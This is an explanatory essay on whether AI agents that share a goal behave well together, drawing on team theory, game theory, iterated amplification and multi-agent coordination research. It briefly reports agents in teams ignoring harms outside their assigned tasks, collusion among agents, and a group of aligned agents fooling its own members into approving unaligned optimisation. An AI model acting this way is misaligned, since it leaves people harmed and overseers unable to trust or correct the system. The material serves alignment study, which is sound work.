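# Shared goals and collective behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

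## What it means for the parts of a system to share a goal

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents work on one job. An agent is a system that observes and acts. Today it is usually a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) with a role, tools such as a file editor or web search, and its own context, which is the text the model works from when it chooses its next step. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, and sub-agents that carry out the pieces.

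Developers accept the added complexity of using several agents because it can improve results. *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes a test in which the AI company Cohere had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recreate 200 programs without seeing their source code. A single agent's versions passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average. Teams of a leader and workers, all using Sol, reached 61.8% but cost four to seven times as much to run.

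In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a team of nine agents, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. Their job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The manager read the task and the existing code, divided the work into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders could all open the shared files, but they couldn't message one another or see the reasoning of the manager or the other coders.

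Although all nine agents were there for the same purpose and so seemed to share a goal, a coder can finish its module without ever running the whole program, let alone checking how many sepsis patients the program would send home. This raises the question of whether a system will behave as its makers intended if all its parts (the agents or modules inside it) have the same goal, or all seem to have good values. The answer depends partly on the kind of system and partly on what it means for a part to have the goal.

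### Three kinds of system

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways an advanced AI could consist of many components. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, but the distinctions are useful for present systems too.

The parts of a system can share a goal if they are modules of a single AI that developers train end to end. The training process scores the output of the whole system and adjusts every module to raise that score. The modules share an objective because none is scored separately, and none needs to represent what the whole system is for.

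Another is a network of specialised services, where each service learns its own task and passes results to the others. Ngo calls this Comprehensive AI Services, a term from Eric Drexler. IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough* describes a similar commercial system, Perplexity Computer, which breaks a job into pieces and sends each piece to a specialised agent. The overall goal then lies mostly in how the services are arranged. A service that summarises documents can work equally well whether the summary ends up in a school essay or a takeover bid.

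Ngo was interested in the collective, in which many individually capable AIs work together much as people do. The members resemble one another, may start out as identical copies, and can each play several roles. Training changes all the modules in a modular system in response to one measure of the whole, but in a collective, as Ngo defines it, training works on each member's policy individually, and the members come to cooperate because it suits their own incentives. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action; for a language-model agent, that is the trained network together with its instructions. Training adjusts the policy using a reward, a number that scores behaviour, so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

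The sepsis team looks like a collective because its agents are copies of one general-purpose model, but it fits the category only loosely, since each coder's job is about as narrow as a service's. Some developers also now train agents together, which brings a collective a step closer to end-to-end training, even though every member remains a complete agent. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts interviews in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach objectives jointly.

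Donald Hobson, in a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, doubted that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many. He suggested some ways to clarify the idea. One that works as a practical test is to cut all the cables between two sets of computers and see whether both sides still show optimising behaviour. A coder that loses contact with the manager can go on improving its module, but half of a neural network will usually produce nothing useful on its own. By this test the sepsis team is nine agents, and it makes sense to ask what goal each one has.

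### Four senses of sharing a goal

Suppose someone claims that the eight coders share the aim of catching sepsis. At least four different things could be true of them:

- the same standard rewarded or selected all of them, and catching sepsis scores well by that standard;
- the manager, or whoever wrote the instructions, told each of them the aim;
- each of them understands the aim well enough to recognise a result that fails it;
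- the aim guides what each of them does.

The parts of a system share an objective when developers use the same standard to instruct, reward or select all of them. The parts may still not understand that objective or act on it.

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), published a few months after his post on collectives, makes the gap between selection and understanding precise by distinguishing an agent's design objectives from its own goals. Design objectives are what the agent's makers, or evolution, selected it to do well at. A part's own goal is an aim that the part represents and that guides its choices. Ngo gives the example of insects, which can contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts. They don't need any idea of the society they are helping to maintain.

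Ngo took his phrase for this, "competence without comprehension", from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, Dennett applied it to both evolution and computing. "Computer" was once a job title for people, who had to understand arithmetic to do the work. Alan Turing saw that a machine could get the same sums right by following simple steps, without understanding them. Natural selection likewise produces intricate designs with no mind behind them. Dennett then compared an Australian termite castle with a building that looks remarkably similar, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. Gaudí worked from plans and passed orders down through layers of subordinates. The termites have no plan or boss, and even the queen does not direct anything. They build the castle by each responding to local triggers according to inherited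 dispositions.

When a breach in a termite mound lets in gusts and upsets the humidity and the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide, the termites reshape the mound until conditions settle. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour* reports that the colony's decision-making can continue for months or even years, far longer than any worker lives. That alone proves little about whether the workers understand the project, since Gaudí also died with his church unfinished. It matters more that a worker needs only the local disturbance to prompt it to act. One can therefore say that the colony makes decisions, as the paper does, or call it clever, as Dennett did, without supposing that any termite has a picture of the repaired mound.

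A shared design objective can produce an excellent joint result even when no part has the goal. In 2020 Ngo put image classifiers in the same class as insects, and probably also AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems that learned to play complex video games. Language-model agents are harder to place because a developer can tell them the aim in plain words and they can discuss it.

Some designs, however, never tell the agents the full aim. In Cohere's teams, as @IT describes them, a worker received only its own subtask. Even when agents are given an instruction, it may be too vague. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search the web. Early on, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two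 others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025, even though all three were working towards the same answer. Anthropic concluded that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

Reward also leaves a system's goal uncertain. In the discussion under his essay, Ngo imagined an AI that is rewarded whenever it solves a maths problem and never gets the chance to acquire resources during training. The AI might learn the goal of solving maths problems by any means, or of solving them by thinking. The rewards would be the same in either case, so they can't show which goal it learned. Two parts with a common reward might therefore learn different goals, and the difference might only show in a situation that training did not include.

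This worry is smaller with copies of one model. Ngo expected copies to understand each other very well and to share goals to a large extent, which seems right for general dispositions. But copies can have different information. The nine agents on the sepsis team run on the same network, but each reads different text, so a coder that has seen only parsing code has much less information than the manager.

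In the remaining case, agents understand the aim but do not act on it. Srinivasan and colleagues report that agents in teams tend to keep to their assigned task even when they notice a harm that they would step in to fix if they were working alone. This does not necessarily mean that the agents lack the right values. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' code whenever it saw fit would also be dangerous.

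### Individual and collective alignment

In one popular definition of AI alignment, which *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* quotes from the researcher Paul Christiano, aligned systems "are trying to do what you want them to do". This definition is hard to apply to a team, because each agent may be trying to do something slightly different, and it is unclear whether the team as a whole is trying to do anything.

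Behaviour is easier to compare. Developers publish specifications of how a model ought to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, count deviation from that constitution as misalignment. They add that this is one of many possible measures, and that it does not settle what ethical behaviour by a group of agents should be. Individual alignment then means that an agent acting alone behaves as its developers' specification intends, and collective alignment means that the joint behaviour and output of the whole system meet the same standard. Keeping the model and the standard fixed lets researchers attribute a difference between individual and collective alignment to the team.

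Shen and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is trivially aligned, so they also score how well the system does its job. This second score involves coordination. The parts are coordinated when their actions fit together so that the joint result is good by the shared objective.

A team of agents can coordinate well and still be misaligned, if it works efficiently at something the specification rules out. Scrupulous agents can also produce bad results because they coordinate poorly. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes what happened when the software company Cursor had large numbers of agents write code together. Two planning agents would sometimes build the same idea in different places and in different ways, each unaware of the other. Few people would call that misaligned, but if poor coordination produces a hospital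 program that misses sepsis cases, it is a failure of collective alignment too.

### Cooperation and conflict

This is puzzling mainly in cooperative systems, where the agents share a goal. Software agents that bargain for a buyer and a seller have opposing goals, so nobody expects them to cooperate. Shen and colleagues restrict their work to cooperative systems, on the grounds that these are more common in practice than competitive ones.

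Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has an exact version of full cooperation. In a common-payoff game every player receives the same payoff from each joint action. If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the payoffs of the n players and a is any combination of their actions, then

u₁(a) = u₂(a) = … = uₙ(a).

When players share a goal, none can gain at another's expense, and an outcome that is best for one is best for all. They can still fail to cooperate. This is miscoordination, one of three kinds of multi-agent failure in a 2025 taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues that Srinivasan and colleagues cite. The other two are conflict, which arises from differing interests, and collusion, which is cooperation that people did not want.

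The label "cooperative" describes the objective that developers assigned to a system. It also describes the agents' own goals only if the agents adopted that objective, so a real system labelled cooperative can still contain some conflict.

### Three positions

People who think about such systems disagree over how much a shared goal secures, and their views fall roughly into three positions.

- A shared goal is enough: capable parts that all have the right aim will find a way to serve it together.
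- Coordination is a separate problem: agents that want exactly the same result can still choose actions that do not fit together, so developers have to solve for the fit as well as for the goal.
- Structure matters more than the values of the parts: what the system does depends mainly on who sees what, who may change what and who answers for the result.

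## The case that a shared goal is enough

The case that a shared goal is enough starts with incentives. Agents that share a goal have no incentive to depart from the best joint outcome, but agents with conflicting goals may have one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. AI agents with conflicting goals could fall into the same trap.

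### The best joint action is stable

Take a common-payoff game with finitely many joint actions. Let u(a) be the payoff that every player receives from the joint action a, and let a* be a joint action with the highest payoff. Write a*₋ᵢ for what everyone except player i does in a*. The proof that a* is an equilibrium takes two lines:

1. If player i alone switches to another action aᵢ, the result is still one of the joint actions, so u(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) ≤ u(a*).
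2. Player i's own payoff is u, so i gains nothing by switching, and the same holds for every other player.

In games where players have different payoffs, the best outcomes for the group may all be unstable, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The result survives when the players see different things. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, let chance pick a world w, after which each agent i makes an observation oᵢ(w) and acts on it. A strategy Sᵢ is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. The team's expected payoff is

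E(S) = Σ_w Pr(w) · u(w, S₁(o₁(w)), …, Sₙ(oₙ(w))).

The same two-line argument holds when strategies replace actions. Randomising can't improve on the best deterministic strategy, because a randomised strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of deterministic ones.

Chu and Halpern had in mind Free Flight, a US aviation programme that lets pilots choose their own routes. Pilots who work for one airline might all take the airline's payoff as their own. Once they have settled on the best set of routes, no pilot can help the airline by switching to a different route, so nobody needs to enforce the plan.

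### Teams whose members know different things

Economists began to work on this problem in the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific theory of organisations and started with an especially simple kind, the team. His collaborator Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information.

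Formally, the world is in some state s. Member i receives information yᵢ and uses a decision rule δᵢ to turn it into a decision dᵢ. The whole team then receives the payoff w(d₁, …, dₙ, s). A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set has a higher expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

A team's set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only its own rule. This is the same as equilibrium, and every team-optimal set of rules satisfies it. The converse would support the case that a shared goal is enough, but it is false in general, because the team may still do better if several members change their rules together. Radner published conditions under which the converse is true in 1962, in a paper that began as Radner and Marschak's *Team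 Decision Problems* (1955).

His theorem covers static teams, in which no member's decision affects what another member observes. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates it for convex costs, which correspond to a concave payoff w. If w is also differentiable in the members' decisions, and some technical conditions keep the relevant averages finite, then any set of rules that no member can improve alone is optimal for the team. If w is strictly concave, there is only one such set.

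A payoff is concave if the midpoint between two joint decisions always does at least as well as the average of the two. Suppose two agents each run a pump and together should supply about 10 units of water, with some wear on each pump. If they pump a and b units, let the payoff be

w = −(a + b − 10)² − a² − b².

For any b, the first agent does best with a = (10 − b)/2, and for any a, the second does best with b = (10 − a)/2. If both start at zero and take turns, the first moves to 5, the second to 2.5, the first to 3.75, and the second to 3.125. They approach the joint optimum of 3⅓ each without either agent needing a plan for both pumps.

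The general proof is short if decisions are numbers that can move freely in either direction. Let δ be person-by-person optimal and let δ′ be any other set of rules. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so in every state

w(δ′) ≤ w(δ) + Σᵢ (∂w/∂dᵢ)(δ′ᵢ − δᵢ).

Member i has already tuned its decision for everything it might observe, so the average of ∂w/∂dᵢ given yᵢ is zero. The change δ′ᵢ − δᵢ depends only on yᵢ. Each term in the sum therefore averages to zero, and the expected payoff of δ′ can't exceed that of δ.

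A concave payoff has no second, lower peak where a team could get stuck, but many of the choices that software teams face don't have concave payoffs. Two modules either use the same data format or they don't, and a compromise between two formats is usually worse than either. Pass marks also make a payoff non-concave. A sepsis program that must catch 95% of cases gets no credit against that requirement for moving from 60% to 70%. Even with a concave payoff, a team can get stuck if the payoff has a kink. Suppose a program is only as good as its worse half, so that w is the smaller of a and b, each between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0.3, neither coder can improve the program alone, although together they could bring it to 1.

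Later work has loosened Radner's conditions but still requires some form of convexity. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) requires the cost to be convex only on average, given the members' combined information. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) proves a similar result for systems that change over time, also under convexity conditions.

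Where the conditions do hold, a team may need little communication. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modelled a group of enterprises that draw on one scarce resource. Each enterprise manager knows their own enterprise's production conditions, and a resource manager knows the total supply. In one arrangement, the resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. With quadratic production functions, expected output is exactly as high as if the enterprises had sent the resource manager everything they knew.

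Groves and Radner also compared that single exchange with complete communication among all the managers. The loss from relying on the single exchange stays below a fixed bound however many enterprises there are, while the value of communicating grows at least in proportion to their number, so the percentage loss shrinks towards zero. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that agents with narrow views can serve a common purpose. But in the model the organiser calculates every manager's decision rule in advance, and under these rules the enterprises don't simply maximise their own profit at a common price.

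### Building a capable agent out of weaker ones

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has asked whether people could combine weak agents they trust into something much more capable that they can still trust. He uses "aligned" in the sense of his definition quoted earlier, which he called "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP in 2021.

His proposal, iterated amplification, produces a series of agents A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the idea, gives the recursion compactly:

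A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

H is a human. The argument that alignment survives is an induction:

1. A[0] is weak, and it is not internally searching for ways to achieve something people don't want.
2. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A[n]. They break a hard problem into easier ones, solve those and combine the answers. The group can do more than any single copy. If A[n] is aligned, and the way the group works together introduces no new harmful search, the group is aligned.
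3. In the distillation step, training produces a single faster agent, A[n+1], that approximates the group. The group is more capable than the agent in training, so it can oversee it.
4. If A[n+1] is aligned too, it takes the place of A[n] and the process repeats.

If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, every agent in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, that alignment does not generally carry over from parts to wholes. In his example, good people are trained to operate the elements of a Turing machine, a simple computer that works by reading and writing symbols, but none of them can see what the whole machine is computing. Their goodness has no effect on what it does. Allowing them to write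 a different symbol when they see fit doesn't help, because they don't know which symbol would lead to a better result.

Christiano described a large group of people who each live for one day and pass messages along without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", adapting the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce sensible Chinese replies. The person in the room doesn't choose what the replies say.

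Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures in a system, so a designer can try to combine agents without adding those pressures. One commenter found this absurd, since even ordinary employees don't always serve their employers' interests. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was a goal he didn't claim to have achieved, and that human employees bring an evolutionary history of such pressure with them. He also listed pressures he was still struggling with, including "memetic" selection, in which some patterns of thought could spread through a group because they are good at spreading, even if no member wanted this to happen.

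This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion much weaker than "a shared goal is enough". Besides the agents' good intentions, the argument now needs a premise about how they interact, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that premise.

In another objection, Yudkowsky imagined agents that each start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He could not see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus, unless they were running a program they didn't understand, in which case their values would not influence the result. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far people can break up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simpler tasks.

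A sceptic in the comments below the post thought that 100,000 scientists who each work for a week, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist who works for a year, because a week is long enough to absorb what earlier scientists had learned and add to it. The sceptic doubted that any number of scientists with two minutes each could do the same safely. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the problem each worker can understand at a time, which also matters for a language-model sub-agent that sees only part of a project.

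Yudkowsky also worried that a clever group might fool its own members into approving of what it does. Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that "we're back to square one" if they do.

In the distillation step, training that rewards an agent for completing a task might also produce unwanted behaviour, because that behaviour is hard to rule out. It is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Christiano hoped to solve this with a more capable overseer that had some insight into the weaker agent's thinking, and with techniques for finding the situations where an agent is most likely to go badly wrong. He considered both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach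 was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed.

The induction also fails if any single round fails. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of getting through 50 rounds would be about 61%. The argument therefore needs either near-perfect rounds or a way to shrink errors. Christiano's hope rests on corrigibility, which *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* roughly defines as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. An agent that is slightly misaligned but still wants to stay correctable might help people fix it. One of the main unresolved disagreements in the comments on Yudkowsky's post was whether such agents tend to drift back towards corrigibility or away from it.

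### Copies and reviewers

A simpler hope for present-day teams is that agents running on the same model will find each other easy to predict, as Ngo expected of copies, and that well-meaning agents will notice and correct one another's mistakes.

Game theory gives the first half of this some support. An agent that knows its partner is a copy might reason that if it changes its mind, the copy will too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between similar language models, represents this with a number b between 0 and 1. Let A be the table of shared payoffs in a symmetric two-player game, and let x and y be strategies, possibly randomised. If both players currently use x, an agent values a switch to y at

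(1 − b)·yᵀAx + b·yᵀAy.

The first term covers the case where the partner stays with x, and the second covers the case where the partner makes the same switch. The paper proves that the strategy that does best when both players use it is an equilibrium for every value of b, so copies don't have to agree on how closely their choices are linked.

However, when two players must use the same strategy, even the best one may serve them poorly. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose one of two modules to work on, scoring 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same one. If both must follow the same rule, they can do no better than each tossing a coin, and they will duplicate work half the time. An orchestrator can solve this by giving them different roles, but the coordination then comes from the role assignment rather than the shared goal.

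In mutual review, three reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors together miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, and if they all had exactly the same blind spots, three would catch no more than one. Their similarity makes them easy to work with but weaker as checks on each other. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is always more capable than the agent it checks, so the scheme doesn't rely on review between equals. Copies can get some independence from reading different material, but experiments are needed to show how much this helps.

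### What the arguments assume

These arguments let agents see different facts but require them to understand their situation in the same way. Chu and Halpern assume that the game is common knowledge. Every player knows the possible worlds and their probabilities, what each player can observe and do, and the resulting payoffs, and knows that the others know this too. Radner's definition also gives the members common beliefs. A worker agent that has received only its own subtask lacks this knowledge of the game.

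The agents must also agree on which equilibrium to play. No agent will want to leave the best joint action once the team has reached it, but an agent that expects the others to settle on something worse may do best to go along with them. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) discusses an alternative, team reasoning, in which the group itself counts as an agent. Each member asks what "we" should do and then does its part. The team reaches the best outcome if every member reasons this way and they all arrive at the same answer.

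Finding the best joint strategy can take an unrealistic amount of competence. Chu and Halpern prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This holds even when two players make only one move each after an initial chance move. A player with two actions and 30 possible observations has 2³⁰ strategies, or about a billion. Their proof takes a logic problem known to be hard, finding values that make a formula true, and turns it into a game. Chance picks a clause of the formula and one of the three terms in it. One player sees only the variable in that term and calls it true or false, while the other sees only the clause and guesses which term chance picked. They score if the guess is right and the first player's call makes the term true. Playing perfectly requires finding values that make the whole formula true. Getting within a fixed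 fraction of the best payoff is just as hard in the worst case, although Chu and Halpern note that people often solve NP-complete problems in practice.

Finally, each part has to act on the shared goal. In game theory this is true by definition, because a payoff is whatever guides a player's choices. Groves and Radner explicitly set the question aside. They treated each manager as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system, and did not ask what would induce a manager to follow the rules or report honestly. A developer can write the shared objective into every agent's instructions, but a coding agent may still work only towards getting its own module accepted.

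## The case that coordination is a separate problem

A team can still fail through miscoordination when every agent acts on the shared goal and the goal is the right one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents have the same objectives, from conflict, where their objectives only partly overlap. Both are failures among agents that should cooperate, whereas collusion happens among agents that should compete, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

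Agents have the same objectives, in the sense used here, when they prefer the same outcomes, as teammates do if they can only win a prize together. Two agents that both want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric objectives, but not identical ones, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins. Hammond and colleagues note that identical objectives are rare among people, since even teammates may care about who scores the winning point, but that developers can easily give several AI agents the same goal. Such a team has a well-defined best result, and the agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it.

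### Getting stuck below the best result

The best joint action is always an equilibrium, as the previous section proved, but a game can also have worse equilibria, and a team that learns by trial and error may settle on one of those. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, show how this happens in their climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

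| | A takes action 1 | A takes action 2 | A takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B takes action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B takes action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents don't know these numbers at the start. They play many rounds, and each keeps an estimate Q of how good each of its actions is. After a round that pays r, an agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

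Q ← Q + λ(r − Q),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agents usually take the action that looks best but sometimes try another, and they experiment less as time goes on.

Early on, both agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, A's three actions earn on average

- (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3,
- (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 ≈ −7.7,
- (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7.

B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. The third action looks best to both agents. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which works out these averages, calls the first action "shadowed" because it gives a high reward only if the other agent also takes it often enough.

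From there, the agents improve one at a time:

1. Both take action 3 and receive 5.
2. While A stays with action 3, B discovers that action 2 pays 6, and switches.
3. Now that B takes action 2, A can get 7 instead of 6 by taking action 2 as well, and switches.
4. Neither agent can improve alone. If either tries action 1, both receive −30. If A returns to action 3 they receive 6, and if B does they receive 0.

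The team settles on a payoff of 7. In Radner's terms, these choices are person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, because the agents could reach 11, but only if both switched to action 1 in the same round. A should try action 1 only if it thinks B is at least 77% likely to do the same, assuming B will otherwise stay with action 2. For B, the threshold is 73%. An agent can therefore be right not to try for 11, even when both agents want it equally.

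In Claus and Boutilier's tests, knowing more about the game did little to help the agents. Agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for each of the nine combinations did little better than agents that ignored each other. They had learned the value of the best combination, but they judged each of their own actions by what the partner had usually done, and the partner had rarely taken action 1.

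Claus and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions on how the agents learn and explore, both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. In another of their games, the agents can get 10 in two different ways, but they are penalised if each tries a different one. They can also play safe and get 2. When the penalty is 100, early experiments make the actions that could lead to 10 look very bad, and the agents almost certainly settle for 2.

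One remedy is optimism, where an agent judges an action by the best result it could have if the partner cooperated. Optimism alone worked poorly in the penalty game because the agents could not agree on which of the two best outcomes to aim for. When Claus and Boutilier weighted the optimistic value by how likely the partner was to match it, the agents reached 10 every time. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that a modern learning method reaches 11 in the climbing game with optimistic updates and gets stuck without them. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and reports that many algorithms either fail to settle on the best result or stop at a safer one. Developers can also change the reward that each agent learns from.

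The game is a better model of a team that has to discover its options than of one that already knows them, because a language model that reads the table could pick 11. For example, two coding agents might have modules that exchange data in an old format. A new format would make the program better, but the program breaks if only one agent adopts it. Each agent tries the new format, runs the tests, and goes back to the old format when they fail. Although the agents share the goal of a better program, neither has any evidence that the new format would provide it.

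### Planning with private information

In the climbing game, nothing changes between rounds, and all that an agent lacks is knowledge of the payoffs and of its partner's next move. Usually the situation also changes as the agents act, and each sees only part of it. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it with these components:

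- a set of states that the world can be in, with a known starting state;
- a set of actions for each of m agents;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ;
- a set of possible observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations after each step;
- one expected reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) for the whole team.

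An agent's policy δᵢ gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had. The problem is to find the policies δ₁, …, δₘ that together maximise the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps.

Bernstein and colleagues study a team of agents with one objective. A single planner who knows all the probabilities writes all the agents' policies in advance. The agents lack only a shared view while they act. In their example, two robots push a box together. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so the planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages, when it has only its own sensors to rely on.

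The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and sees one of two things at each step. Over five steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories it could face, and its policy needs an action for each. One agent therefore has 2⁶² possible policies (more than four billion billion). Over ten steps it has 2²⁰⁴⁶.

A single agent with a partial view also has many policies to choose from, but it can summarise everything it has seen as a belief state, which lists how likely each state of the world is, and plan from that. Two agents that have seen different things don't have a common belief state. What agent A should do depends on what agent B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know what B has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies the lack of a common belief state as the reason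 decentralised planning is harder.

Complexity theory measures how much harder planning is with several agents than with one. When one agent can see the whole state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one agent and a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods can take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, each with a partial view, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so unlike many results in complexity theory, this one doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. The best exact method probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself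 grows exponentially.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. Take a large square grid and some types of tile, with rules about which types may sit next to each other. Chance picks two squares. One agent sees only the position of the first square, the other sees only the position of the second, and each names a tile for its own square. They lose a point if

- the squares are the same and the tiles differ,
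- the first square is the top left corner and its tile is not the required one, or
- the first square is directly to the left of the second, or directly above it, and the tiles may not sit that way.

Since the agents don't know how their squares are related, they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have both memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a 1,024-by-1,024 grid, it takes 40 steps to tell the agents the two positions, but the tiling has to cover more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

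These are worst-case results about finding the best possible plan, and many real problems have features that make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study teams with a single shared objective and identify classes of problem that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. These include problems where team members don't affect each other's part of the world or each other's observations. They also give two algorithms that find the best plan for some goal-directed tasks in polynomial time. A developer can use this by dividing work so that the agents rarely depend on what the others have seen. In the general case, though, no method can find the best joint plan quickly, however capable the planner is. Real teams have to approximate, and if two agents approximate differently, their plans may not work together.

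### Conventions that clash

Sometimes several good plans are easy to find, but each works only if everyone follows the same one. Driving on the left is safe if everybody does it, and so is driving on the right. Agents that train together can settle on either, but they run into trouble when they meet an agent that trained elsewhere and settled on the other.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired in simulated traffic, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each specialised model was following the rules it had learned, and both were trying to let the vehicle through. The researchers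 deliberately created the conflict and used models that are now old, so the result shows how such a failure works but not how common it is.

Researchers have studied the problem in most detail using Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and cards numbered 1 to 5. The players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack for each colour in numerical order, and a perfect game scores 25. Three wrongly played cards end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards, but hints are limited, so experienced players give them extra meanings.

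Researchers usually train Hanabi agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, wanted agents capable of zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with partners they had never met. They trained 12 agents with the leading self-play method of the time, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. They then paired agents from different training runs, a test known as cross-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, which is close to perfect, but 2.52 in cross-play.

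The agents had developed private codes. One agent gave a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each code worked well within the training run that produced it.

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, Other-Play, with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a lever that pays 1, but two agents that trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so it is the sensible choice with a stranger, but an agent trained to maximise its score with itself will never choose it.

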